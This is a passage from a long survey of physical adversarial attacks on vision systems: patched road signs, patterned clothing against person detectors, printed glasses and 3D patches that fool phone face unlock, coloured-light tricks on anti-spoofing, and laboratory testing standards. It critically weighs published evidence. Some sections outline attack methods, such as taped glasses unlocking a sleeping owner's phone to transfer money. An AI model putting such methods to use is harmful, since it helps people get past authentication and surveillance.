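Biton and colleagues did not test people, and they say the method does not work on moving objects because the projector can't follow them. An attacker would also need a clear line of sight and access to the detector's responses throughout the computation. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how much of the effect an attacker can recover by computing the pattern at the site, which someone printing a T-shirt at home cannot do.

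### Patches in real scenes

Physical tests are slow, so most of them cover few scenes. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took a middle course and added patches digitally to 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, their software works out the viewing angle and the lighting, then distorts and shades the patch to match. The shading step is

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

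where $P$ is the patch, $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. On a sign in shadow, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a nearly white pixel of 0.9 becomes a dull 0.46. To choose and check these methods, the researchers photographed 44 signs with and without a real patch.

They compared the results with the usual shortcut, which is to paste a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. An attack succeeded if a sign that the detector had recognized went undetected or got the wrong label:

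| Detector | Small patch, drawn sign | Small patch, real scene | Large patch, drawn sign | Large patch, real scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The small patch was 10 inches (25 centimetres) square, and the large one was two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches. The shortcut overstated the success of every attack and was a poor guide to which kinds of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting mattered most, and success against YOLOF rose by 23 percentage points when the researchers left out the shading step.

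Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten road signs less than people had believed. Adversarial training strengthened that conclusion by cutting the small patch's success rate to between 0.1% and 12.7%. But the large patch still defeated two of the three detectors trained this way on more than half of the signs. The large patch is the better comparison for clothing, because an outfit can cover most of the wearer. However, signs are flat and stiff, unlike clothing, and the main test did not use printed patches, so its results leave out the losses that Biton and colleagues measured.

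Two benchmarks from 2026 test the effect of moving the camera. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built a three-dimensional copy of a real scene from photographs, attached a patch to an object in it and rendered the view from other positions. To check the method, they took matching photographs in seven real scenes. Its success rates agreed with those in the photographs at 99.3% on their overall measure, compared with 93.5% for patches pasted onto flat images.

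Pasted patches predicted the overall success rate roughly correctly, but when the camera was close and to the side, they predicted high success where the real patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can still face the camera at angles where a real one would look narrow and slanted. In 87 further scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that a patch that worked from its original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

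*ALLUDE* (2026) identifies a related error in simulated video. Software that pastes a patch into each finished frame can misplace it by a couple of pixels, which makes the patch's appearance change sharply from one frame to the next in a way that a printed patch's cannot. According to the paper, this error makes attacks look stronger, and defences weaker, than they are.

Neither benchmark is a test of clothing on people. Yuan and Zhang restrict theirs to flat patches in mostly static scenes.

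### Who takes part in the tests

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven well-known papers on attacks that people wear or carry, with particular attention to those the press had covered. One of the attacks altered the model's training data, so it is not a physical adversarial example in the sense used here. Six of the papers reported physical tests with 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 people, and the seventh, by Thys and colleagues, did not give a number. Many of the participants were the researchers who ran the tests or their friends and colleagues.

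A test on one person is very weak evidence of how often the attack will work for others. If a shirt hides all five people in a random sample, it could still fail for as many as 45% of wearers, at 95% confidence. With 20 successes out of 20, the limit would be 14%. Colleagues from one laboratory are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The lack of variety among participants could affect the results, because skin colour may change how projected light or a printed pattern looks beside it, and a shirt stretches differently on people of different builds. Albert and colleagues could not tell whether such differences matter, because the papers had hardly tested them. None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval, and only one, which involved infrared lights pointed at the face, considered possible harm to participants.

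Albert and colleagues had a practical reason for concern, because activists had approached several of them about using these techniques in dangerous situations. An average from one laboratory gives such a person a poor basis for deciding whether to walk past a camera. They recommend that tests include the groups most exposed to surveillance and vary height, weight and body shape, and that researchers publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

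A later clothing study, *BadPatch* (2024), used more people. Its 20 participants wore nine T-shirt designs in places including a canteen, a shopping centre and an underground station. The researchers published the 1,131 photographs, which is an improvement because others can test other detectors on them. But they took the photographs over six months while repeatedly refining the attack, so the set is not a clean test of one finished method.

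### Replies from the designers of attacks

Niederhut himself notes that his copies do not show that the original patterns failed. Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues printed from their own files, at sizes they had chosen, and a proper replication would need those files and dimensions. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 are not replications either, since they measure attacks under new conditions.

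Designers can also allow for the losses that others have measured when they make a pattern. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) address the loss of fine detail at a distance in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. Their program groups neighbouring pixels into larger areas of a single colour, and adjusts the borders and colours of these areas while it computes the patch. This is a plausible remedy for the collapse that Niederhut saw in his shrunken frames.

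Bagley and colleagues compared their patches with earlier designs by showing each one on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. Every patch had the same pose and position, which made the comparison fair, and theirs did better than the earlier ones. The test does not show how a patch would perform on a shirt, because it leaves out the effects of printing and creased fabric.

Other teams report patches that better withstand changes of angle and general wear. *DePatch* (2024) found that two older patches lost most of their effect under simulated physical changes, while its own lost notably less. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches 24 centimetres square kept a high success rate across different distances and angles. In both cases, the teams were testing patches they had designed. Yuan and Zhang provide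 some independent support for the general approach. In their scenes, patches computed with realistic changes of viewpoint worked over a wider range. The penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt detail mainly affected how printable and smooth the patches were.

Lighting is harder to deal with. Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes and noise while computing their patches, but this made no clear difference to the results. Biton and colleagues overcame the colour problem only by working on site with a projector.

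Niederhut's pattern survived printing and filming well enough to fool YOLOv2 but never fooled YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, so more realistic simulation would not fix that failure either. The attacker has to optimize the pattern against several detectors at once, as Zhu and colleagues did for their thermal coat.

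## Tests on phones, access terminals and commercial face-matching services

Most laboratory experiments attacked a face-matching network alone. A few teams have tested their patterns on products, where the image has to pass through the device's own camera and get past any checks the maker has added. In January 2021 RealAI, a Chinese team from Tsinghua University's AI institute, claimed that a pair of glasses with a printed pattern had unlocked 19 Android phones.

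### RealAI's glasses

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes a test by RealAI. A program used a photo of the phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes. The testers printed the pattern, cut it out, stuck it to a glasses frame and looked at the phone while wearing the glasses. According to RealAI, all 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, while the only iPhone tested, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The Android phones came from the top five Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI also said that it had passed the face checks in some government and financial apps, and had opened a bank account online while posing as somebody else.

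This was a physical attack on whole products, but the figures are RealAI's own. Kang mentions no outside confirmation and doesn't name the phones or give the number of testers or of attempts per phone. BestHub's unsigned article *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a weak source, adds that the testers enrolled the same face on all 20 phones. If the same person also wore the glasses each time, RealAI tested 19 phones with only one pairing of attacker and owner. Sharif and colleagues found that success could range from 0% to 100% depending on who impersonated whom, so a second pairing might have done much worse.

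Neither article mentions a control for the computed pattern, such as glasses carrying an unaltered photo of the owner's eyes. If that photo also opened the phones, the computation was unnecessary. BestHub describes the program as making the pattern more similar to the owner's eyes, so the finished print may have looked rather like a photo of them.

Face unlock on phones of that generation may have been weak in general. The security company IOActive tested several phones with 2D face unlock, which relies on a flat picture without depth. *Biometric Hacking* (2022) reports that the company got past the check on every phone for at least one participant.

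### What a depth sensor adds

To an ordinary camera, a sheet of paper with the right colours can look like part of a face. A depth sensor can detect the paper because it measures how far away each point is, and a flat strip has no nose bridge or eye sockets. Infrared light can also reveal it, because ink that matches skin in daylight may look quite different in infrared. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a flat attack that stands out in both depth and infrared images.

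Face ID's depth camera is a plausible reason the iPhone 11 resisted the attack. But the iPhone also had a different matching network and threshold from the other 19 phones, so testing one iPhone can't show which difference was responsible.

Chen, Ma and Ma studied Face ID for the Chinese company Tencent. In *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (2019), they found that once Face ID recognizes glasses, it stops taking depth information from the area around the eyes, where RealAI put its pattern. If the iPhone 11 worked the same way, its depth sensor would not have detected that the print was flat, but it would still have measured the nose, cheeks and jaw, which had the attacker's shape. Depth sensing may therefore have stopped RealAI by making the match fail, without the phone detecting a fake.

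Chen and colleagues used this gap in an attack presented at the Black Hat security conference. Face ID normally checks that the owner's eyes are open and looking at the phone. The researchers put tape on the lenses of ordinary glasses to resemble open eyes in an infrared image, then placed the glasses on a sleeping owner. The phone unlocked, and they transferred money through a payment app. The glasses took less than two minutes to make, involved no computed pattern and did not need to be tailored to the victim.

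This was a much narrower success than opening a stranger's phone with one's own face. The matcher correctly accepted the owner's face, and the tape defeated only the attention check. The Next Web's *Researchers break iPhone's FaceID by putting modified glasses on unconscious people* (2019) notes that the victim has to be unconscious. The paper reports a demonstration and doesn't give the number of attempts, but it shows that someone who understands how a product handles a special case, here glasses, may get further with tape than with a neural network. The paper also describes hardware for injection attacks.

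### Patterns printed in relief

If a system can detect a print because it is flat, the attacker can print in three dimensions instead. Yang and colleagues did this with an attack they call AT3D. Their patch has the contours of a real face, covers the eyes and nose, and sticks to the attacker's skin.

The difficulty is the number of things to adjust. A detailed face model has 35,709 points, each with three coordinates and three colour values, which makes over 214,000 numbers. A program that changes them all freely produces spiky surfaces that work poorly on models it was not computed on. Yang and colleagues instead used a 3D morphable model, a statistical summary of many scanned faces:

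$$S = \bar{S} + B_{id}\,\alpha + B_{exp}\,\beta \qquad T = \bar{T} + B_{tex}\,\tau$$

$S$ is the shape of a face and $T$ its colouring, and $\bar{S}$ and $\bar{T}$ are their averages. The $B$ terms describe how faces typically differ in identity, expression and colouring. The program adjusts only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$, 224 numbers in total, to raise the attacker's similarity to the victim on an open-source model. Because it adjusts only these numbers, the result still looks like part of a face.

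In digital tests on a commercial matching service, patches succeeded in 45% of cases when they started from random noise and in 85% when they started from the victim's own face, turned to fit the attacker's pose. The finished patch is therefore partly a mask of the victim. Yang and colleagues don't report a physical test of a control patch, a relief print of the victim's eyes and nose with no adversarial optimization, so it is unclear how much the optimization contributed. Someone with the equipment to print this patch could also print a whole mask.

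The researchers formed 50 pairs of attacker and victim, printed a patch for each pair, and first sent photos of the attackers to commercial online services. On three matching services (Amazon, Face++ and Tencent), the average similarity to the victim rose from 9–24 to 75–84 out of 100. Four anti-spoofing services accepted the faces as live in 41, 46, 48 and 48 of the 50 cases. One of these, FaceID, is from the makers of Face++, not Apple. All four work from a picture without requiring the user to blink or turn their head.

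These anti-spoofing results are less impressive than they look because the services received uploaded photos, so they had no depth or infrared data, and the attackers were live people with most of their own skin showing. The paper gives no rates for flat patches or bare faces on the same services.

The tests on complete devices are more informative. Yang and colleagues used two phones with depth cameras and two access terminals with both depth and infrared cameras. They withheld the makers' names and identified the devices only by number:

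| Device | Pairs tested | Accepted as the victim |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 50 | 23 |
| S-2 | 10 | 6 |
| S-3 | 10 | 7 |
| S-4 | 10 | 3 |

Device S-1 also output its similarity scores. The attacker scored above the default threshold in 33 of the 50 pairs, and presentation attack detection then stopped ten of those attempts. A test of the matcher alone would have given a success rate of 66%, but the device accepted 46%. That is still high for a device with a depth camera, and it is the best published evidence here that a depth sensor does not rule out impersonation. The other three results are imprecise because each comes from only ten pairs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

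How the victims were enrolled could change how much these numbers mean. The researchers write that they "import" the victims' information into the devices, but don't say whether each victim sat in front of the camera. A device that had only a photo would have no record of the depth of the victim's face, so it would have less to compare the attacker with. In that case, the devices could have been easier to fool than a stolen phone whose owner had enrolled in person.

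Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) are more optimistic about the method in their survey, *Face De-Identification*. They write that many early patches lost much of their effect when filmed by a camera, and they credit AT3D with closing this gap by modelling how the camera captures the picture. The device tests partly support this, but they don't show that AT3D works on any product whose maker can be identified.

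### A portrait under coloured light

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvColor, an attack in which the attacker wears nothing special and shows the camera a printed photo of the victim. A lamp lights the photo in a colour that a program has chosen to make presentation attack detection accept it as a live face. The light doesn't need to deceive the matcher, because the photo already looks like the victim.

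The program searches only for the amounts of red, green and blue in the lamp's light. It needs only the detector's yes-or-no answers, and it simulates changes in angle, brightness and glare so that the colour will also work with a real lamp. The search takes about 24,000 queries on average. The lamp and tripod together cost less than $38.

Reports of this experiment can easily give the impression that it defeated a product. The pipeline consisted of three research components that Cao and colleagues put together:

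- CDCN++, a presentation attack detection model, trained on a public set of videos of 50 people;
- LightQNet, which scores the quality of a face picture;
- a free, pre-trained face-matching program.

The researchers photographed the prints with an iPhone 13 and ran these models on the photos on a computer. CDCN++ accepted 7% of the prints as live faces in ordinary light and 96% under the chosen colours, in the most favourable arrangement of lamp and camera. The reported success rate for the whole pipeline was 88%. By the paper's definition, this is a percentage of only the photos that had already passed the first two stages. If so, the success rate among all photos would be at most $0.96 \times 0.88$, or about 84%.

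Cao and colleagues also looked for a single colour that would work on any photo. Their best one fooled CDCN++ with 95% of photos when the lamp was off to one side, but only 60% when the camera was. The corresponding rates for the pipeline were 87% and 42%. An attacker at a door can choose where to hold a photo, so the camera's angle is less of an obstacle there than it would be for somebody walking past a surveillance camera.

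The researchers also tried two commercial anti-spoofing services, which they call Company A and Company B. Of 500 photos, Company A's service accepted 10.6% and Company B's accepted 3.2%. This was not a fair trial of the method, because limited access prevented the researchers from computing colours for these services, so they used random ones. They attribute the failures partly to checks that a maker could add without knowing anything about adversarial examples. Both services required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper, and Company B's software often rejected pictures in coloured light before the anti-spoofing model had examined them.

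Cao and colleagues think it doesn't matter that the lamp is visible, because many access systems are unattended. They also surveyed people in the industry, who rated simple attacks like this one as a greater threat than subtle ones.

### Dodging with a phone screen

*From Pixels to Reality* tested dodging on a commercial face-recognition camera in 2026. In its attack, DiPA, the user uploads a portrait and within ten minutes to an hour receives a pattern to display on a phone held near the mouth. The program computes the pattern using three open-source models, without access to the camera's software.

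Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, giving 125 recognition attempts for each version of the attack. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of attempts with one version and 48% with the other. With three older patches shown on the same screen, it failed in only 24–28%. The researchers also report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognizing people. This is the right control, but they give no numbers for it.

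The version with the usual smoothness penalty did better. The researchers had expected better results without it, because a screen doesn't blur fine detail as a printer does. With five people, a difference of eight percentage points may be due to chance.

The paper also lists two "online" systems, MobileFaceNet and Face++. MobileFaceNet is a published research model. Face++ is a real service, but the paper gives only its similarity scores, which averaged 0.76–0.78 for DiPA and 0.78–0.80 for the older patches. Without a threshold, we can't tell whether Face++ would have failed to recognize anyone.

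The researchers tested the attack on a real camera product whose software they could not see. The test lacks a convincing use for the attack, because avoiding recognition at a locked door only keeps an employee outside. Against a watchlist camera, the person would have to hold the phone at their mouth for as long as they were in view, and at these rates the system would still recognize them in about half of its attempts. The researchers informed the camera's manufacturer, which they don't name. They report no fix and say they did not test the manufacturer's own defences.

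### Ghost Attack's reflections

*Ghost Attack* (October 2026) tested no commercial products, although it describes a danger to commercial security systems and kiosks. The researchers trained two of the three anti-spoofing models themselves and took the third from a free software package. They used screens instead of live people, with a laptop showing the "attacker's" face and a tablet supplying the reflection of the target, and filmed the combination with a phone. The tests included no depth-sensing hardware.

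Because the experiment used photos on a laptop screen, it provides very little evidence about whether a reflection over a real face would get past a good anti-spoofing detector. The three models tested were poor at spotting screens, even though showing a photo on a screen is one of the oldest presentation attacks. They accepted 90–95% of the photos as live faces with no reflection added, and 80–96% with a strong reflection. For two of the three models, adding the reflection made acceptance slightly less likely.

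The reflection also rarely made a matcher identify the attacker as the target. The researchers set each matcher to accept one stranger in 100, which is lax for a product. Across all strengths of reflection, the five models matched the attacker to the target in 0–7% of frames. ArcFace matched about 14% of frames to the wrong person, but nearly always to someone other than the target. Such errors might open a door where faces are checked against a long list of employees, but they wouldn't unlock a particular person's phone.

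### How laboratories test for false faces

Makers can pay an independent laboratory to attack their products. These tests usually follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the international standard on presentation attacks that covers testing and reporting. It uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software takes for genuine faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it takes for attacks.

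Suppose a laboratory gets these results for an invented product:

| Shown to the camera | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Photo or video on a screen | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If the product also rejects 15 of 500 genuine users, its BPCER is 3%. Pooling the attacks would give 29 successes in 400, or about 7%, which would hide the higher rate for masks. The standard therefore treats each kind of object separately. The 20% figure matters most to a buyer, because an attacker will pick whatever works best. Making the software stricter would catch more masks but also reject more genuine users, so an APCER is of little use without the BPCER at the same setting.

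A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of attacks that get through the whole system. Unlike the other two rates, it covers whether the matcher accepts the false face as the right person. The 23 successes in 50 on device S-1 correspond to a rate of 46%.

The standard defines how to count but leaves the choice of attack objects to the tester. Certification schemes add rules for that choice. For example, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passwordless login, publishes biometric requirements, and accredited laboratories test products against them. Such schemes generally grade attacks by the time, money and skill they require. A certificate covers only the objects tested. If the invented product above also accepted computed glasses in half of attempts, its worst APCER would be 50%, but a laboratory that had not tested such glasses would not find this out.

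NIST ran its first public comparison of anti-spoofing software in 2023, reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). The comparison covered software that works on ordinary 2D pictures and requires no action from the user. According to a company announcement on GuruFocus that quotes the report's main figures, NIST tested 82 algorithms on about 20,000 attacks, in nine categories, and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 were also designed to detect evasion (dodging).

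The results depended heavily on the object. One company's software had an APCER near zero for printed photos and screens, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. Silicone masks were much harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the mask test, and calls higher rates unworkable in practice. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* notes that combining several algorithms improved the results.

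ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program* identifies two of the nine categories, a flexible silicone mask and a photo on paper or a screen, and adds that NIST has not fully disclosed the others. The others could include adversarial patterns, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they do. A good score in this evaluation is therefore no evidence of resistance to RealAI's glasses or AT3D's patches. It is also no evidence about phones with depth cameras, since the evaluation used only 2D pictures.

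The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested 21 complete systems on phones, allowing each to reject at most 3% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one company's software stopped every attack and met the 3% limit on two Android phones, but exceeded it on an iPhone 14. Only one other system that asks nothing of the user stopped every attack, and it rejected too many genuine users on all three phones. A product that stops all of 150 attacks could still have a true error rate of about 2%.

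Anti-spoofing software may detect a computed pattern even if it was not trained on any, because flat, oddly coloured paper on a face resembles other fakes. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) reports that anti-spoofing models detect a substantial number of adversarial examples, which makes attacks on complete systems less practical, and therefore proposes attacks on the recognition and anti-spoofing models together. Adding computed glasses and relief patches to the standard set of test objects would show how far makers can rely on this detection, and would be cheap because laboratories already print masks.

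### Old phones and unnamed makers

Physical adversarial examples have opened real phones and access terminals, if the accounts of RealAI and of Yang and colleagues are accurate. The two accounts are not independent, because two of the researchers behind AT3D were interns at RealAI during the work. An outside laboratory could settle the question by buying a few current phones, enrolling their owners in person, and comparing glasses bearing a computed pattern with a plain photo of the owner's eyes.

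Nobody can repeat the published tests exactly, because neither team named the devices. Withholding the names protects owners, but it also prevents them from finding out whether their phone failed and prevents outsiders from checking whether the maker has fixed it. None of these papers and articles reports a fix. Chen and colleagues recommended that Face ID examine the texture and depth of the eyes even when the user wears glasses. Their paper, written before the conference, records no response from Apple.

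RealAI's 2021 result is good evidence that makers sold weak face unlock on a large scale at that time, but it is a poor guide to the phones on sale in 2026. The newest phone in the test is now almost six years old. Makers can change face-matching software through an update, so a phone that failed in 2021 may behave differently today. A current model may also have a depth sensor that its predecessor lacked, or lack one that its predecessor had.

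What the product protects and who is watching probably matter more than its age. A relief patch glued over the eyes and nose would look strange to a receptionist, as would someone holding a portrait under a coloured lamp. At an unattended side door, neither attack has to fool a person, and the attacker can come back another night with a different print.

Opening a bank account from home is the least supervised case. Applicants use their own phones in lighting they control, and if one bank's app rejects them, they can try another's. RealAI's claim to have opened an account this way is more worrying than its unlocking of 19 phones, since a thief would first have to steal the phone and find a photo of its owner. But someone who controls the phone can feed the app a false video without showing the camera anything.

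## Tests of patterned clothing and printed patches on deployed cameras

Police cameras are harder to test than phones because they belong to somebody else and send their alerts to a control room. Designers of patterned clothing therefore mostly test it on an open-source detector connected to their own camera. None of the garments described here has a published success rate against a surveillance system in use. One designer tried a pattern on a working roadside camera, but he put it on a car rather than on clothing. The best measurements on deployed cameras come from related research on how production cars recognise road signs.

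### CV Dazzle and the clothing brands

The artist Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle at New York University in 2010, using make-up and hair styles meant to stop software from finding a face. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), CV Dazzle targeted Viola–Jones-type detectors, which look for simple arrangements of light and dark, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them. Paint on one cheek or a lock of hair across the nose can break up those arrangements.

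Neural networks learn from faces with beards, shadows and sunglasses, and depend much less on a few fixed contrasts. Harvey now warns that the CV Dazzle looks no longer work, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* (2026). Face recognition also struggled with medical masks early in the pandemic and then steadily improved, as Reuter recalls in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* (2026). Critics of such tricks expect the same for clothing, because companies can train their software on the new patterns. The comparison with masks may overstate that risk, since companies had a strong reason to adapt to something millions of people wore and have very little reason to adapt to a shirt that a few hundred people own. A routine software update could still make the pattern ineffective by accident.

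The Italian brand Cap_able uses a method that its founder Rachele Didero patented with the Politecnico di Milano. According to Assodigitale, the brand's Manifesto Collection aims to make software classify the wearer as a dog, a zebra or a giraffe. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* (2023) reports a broader claim, that the clothes make people invisible to facial recognition. NtechLab, which sells face-recognition software, replied that its technology works anyway. Both companies had a commercial interest in their claims, but both claims can be partly right, because an object detector may classify a patterned jumper as a giraffe while a face-recognition system still finds the uncovered face above it.

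Urban Privacy sells patterned scarves, hoodies and T-shirts. Its cofounder Nicole Scheller says in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* (2026) that adversarial fashion can protect identity and, because it is so eye-catching, also raise awareness. Being eye-catching is fine at a demonstration, but it works against the protection where a guard is watching the screens.

Hill (2026), in the July Guardian article *'Adversarial clothing'*, asks whether such clothing is about to become mainstream and reports experts' warnings that its effect depends on the surveillance system and the conditions. In August, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the idea cool but worried that it is "mostly security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them (*Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, 2026). He quoted a critic, Bell, who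 said that "none of these products are tried and tested" but still saw some value in the clothes as a visible sign of resistance. Schneier added that even a successful test would not show that the clothing works against the next version of the software.

The problem Schneier raises about updates is harder to solve than the lack of tests. A clothing brand could pay for a good test, but it would have to repeat the test after every update, and an outsider usually doesn't know when a police force has installed an update.

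The news site 404 Media tested glasses with lenses that reflect infrared light, according to the newsletter article *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* (2026). Face ID would not unlock an iPhone for somebody wearing them, and the wearer's eyes appeared black in infrared photos. An ordinary camera in daylight could still identify the person. The lenses block light that one kind of sensor needs instead of using a computed pattern, so their effect should depend less on which model analyses the picture.

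### A shirt at Kottbusser Tor

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert acknowledges that he can claim little for *Digital Camouflage*, a short-sleeved shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes. Weckert (2026) says he trained the pattern with open-source code from Hu and colleagues, whose 2022 texture covers a whole garment, and that he tested it on YOLO detectors.

He told 404 Media that the process starts with a random pattern, then changes its colours or rotates and flips parts of it until YOLO no longer detects a person.

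In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter Koebler (2026) describes testing the shirt himself. When he stood in front of Weckert's camera, a screen showed a green box around him labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he put the shirt in front of himself and came back when he pulled it away. It disappeared again when he repeated the test.

This shows that the pattern can suppress a YOLO detection after printing and filming. The conditions were favourable, because Koebler faced the camera and held the shirt up in front of him, so it wasn't stretched over a moving body. He doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt the same way, which would have taken only a few seconds. Holding up any large piece of cloth covers much of the torso, which by itself makes a detector less accurate, though a plain shirt would probably not have removed the detection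 box so cleanly.

In Weckert's own demonstration, the detector draws boxes around passers-by but not around the wearer. Gizmodo points out that it found even people far in the background while missing the man at the front. The passers-by serve as a rough control, since they show that the detector was working normally on everyone else. Weckert gives no success rate, and he notes that results vary with the model, distance, angle and lighting.

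Weckert took his pictures at Kottbusser Tor, a busy transport hub where Berlin's police were about to introduce automated video analysis. The pictures don't show the shirt defeating the police system. The green boxes come from Weckert's own copy of YOLO, and he says he makes no claim about any government system. Reuter's article of 17 August already carried a photo of the shirt there, and Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets* (2026) reports that police only began installing the roughly 30 cameras in late August. The cameras went live in early November for a four-week trial.

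Some coverage made stronger claims than Weckert did. The summary of Ravenscroft's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* (2026), in the design magazine Dezeen, describes a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems".

Weckert says the authorities are keeping the Berlin system's manufacturer secret. The shirt might work if the system uses YOLO, but the manufacturer could have trained its detector on footage from high cameras or chosen a lower detection threshold. Niederhut's pattern for YOLOv2 did not hide its wearer from YOLOv3 in any of his frames. Weckert expects to release a new pattern with every new version of YOLO.

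It is also unclear what the shirt would achieve there if it worked. According to Upworthy, the software uses no face recognition but alerts officers to fights and other emergencies, and the officers then look at the real footage. Weckert worries that it will report homeless people for lying on the ground. To prevent that, the pattern would have to work on somebody lying down, filmed from above, with the shirt crumpled or under a blanket. In a fight, the software could still detect the other person. If the wearer collapsed, a missed detection might delay help.

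Weckert uses the shirt to ask whether a city should trust and install a surveillance system that a piece of fabric can defeat. His demonstration doesn't show that fabric can defeat Berlin's system, but it does give a good reason to let outsiders test the system before the city extends it to other squares.

### A detector taken out of a camera

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, got closer to deployed equipment. His project, noRecognition, also called DarkCogswell, generates patterns by computer and tests them on eleven models. He presented it in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. Kymberlee Price, a member of Black Hat's review board, listed his talk among those she wanted to see, which confirms that it was on the programme but doesn't confirm its results. The figures below come second-hand from Assodigitale and hamradio.my,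 which took them from the project's research material. The hamradio.my account is enthusiastic enough to call for some caution.

rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*, reports that Swearingen took apart the model file from cameras made by Flock Safety, whose number-plate readers operate in thousands of American communities. With that file, he could mount a white-box attack on a product's own detector.

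Only one of the eleven models in hamradio.my's list, a person detector, comes from a deployed camera. The other ten are familiar research models such as YOLOv8, RetinaFace and ArcFace. In total, the list has five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. Assodigitale, however, lists Axon body cameras and cameras that use Clearview AI, a face-search service, among the targets. The research models may be stand-ins for these products. If so, success against ArcFace is weak evidence of success against Clearview AI.

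Swearingen spent a year on the project. He first attacked single algorithms, then turned to reinforcement learning. Whenever a detector recognized the subject, the program changed the pattern and tried again. By the project's count, the program ran 31.7 million such tests. Most were steps in the search, so the total doesn't measure how often the finished patterns work.

hamradio.my describes a better evaluation than most clothing brands offer. The program scores each pattern on people it did not use during the search, and from several angles, with attention to the worst one. It also compares the pattern with a solid black garment of the same size:

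$$\text{effect of the pattern} = \text{misses with the pattern} - \text{misses with the black garment}$$

If a detector missed people in 65% of cases with the pattern and 10% with the black garment, the effect attributed to the pattern would be 55 percentage points. Subtracting the black garment's rate removes the effect of covering the body. A random pattern in the same colours would be a better control.

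The best reported result on the detector from the camera is 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%. On the ordinary YOLOv5 model, the figure is 90%. A case counts as a miss when the confidence falls below 0.25, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than the 0.7 threshold Zhu and colleagues used for their thermal coat. Neither account gives the miss rate for people in the black garment in these tests, so the pattern's effect could be smaller than these figures suggest.

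Both percentages come from digital tests, in which the program simulated the printing and filming and had full access to the models. A real hoodie would also be subject to printing losses like those that Biton and colleagues measured, so 61.7% is not a prediction of how it would perform on the street.

rawveg identifies the camera's model as a version of YOLOv5, the same family as the detector with the 90% figure. If the tests were otherwise alike, the version in the product was considerably harder to fool, even for an attacker who had a copy on his own computer. Different training images could explain the difference.

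Some of Swearingen's ideas failed altogether. rawveg, citing a report in Dark Reading, says he abandoned shirts printed with text and shirts printed with dozens of human faces before he settled on dense geometric patterns. More importantly, Assodigitale notes that the project has not demonstrated any single pattern that works against all eleven models. This is a problem for a pedestrian who passes a shop camera, a doorbell camera and a police camera on the same street in the same shirt.

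The title of the Black Hat talk was a question about whether a pattern on clothing could fool facial recognition, but the strongest reported results concern the detection of bodies. The notes to Shared Security Podcast's interview with Swearingen, *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* (2026), describe person detection and facial recognition as different problems. Someone who buys the hoodie to avoid a watchlist may easily miss this distinction.

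By 4 September the project's Kickstarter campaign had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people, against a goal of $5,000. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen keeps his most effective patterns off the website so that camera operators can't train their models on them. Secrecy is a reasonable way to protect the patterns, but it also makes them harder for anyone else to check. Giving a few garments to an independent tester who agreed not to publish the designs would solve much of this problem.

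### One car and one roadside camera

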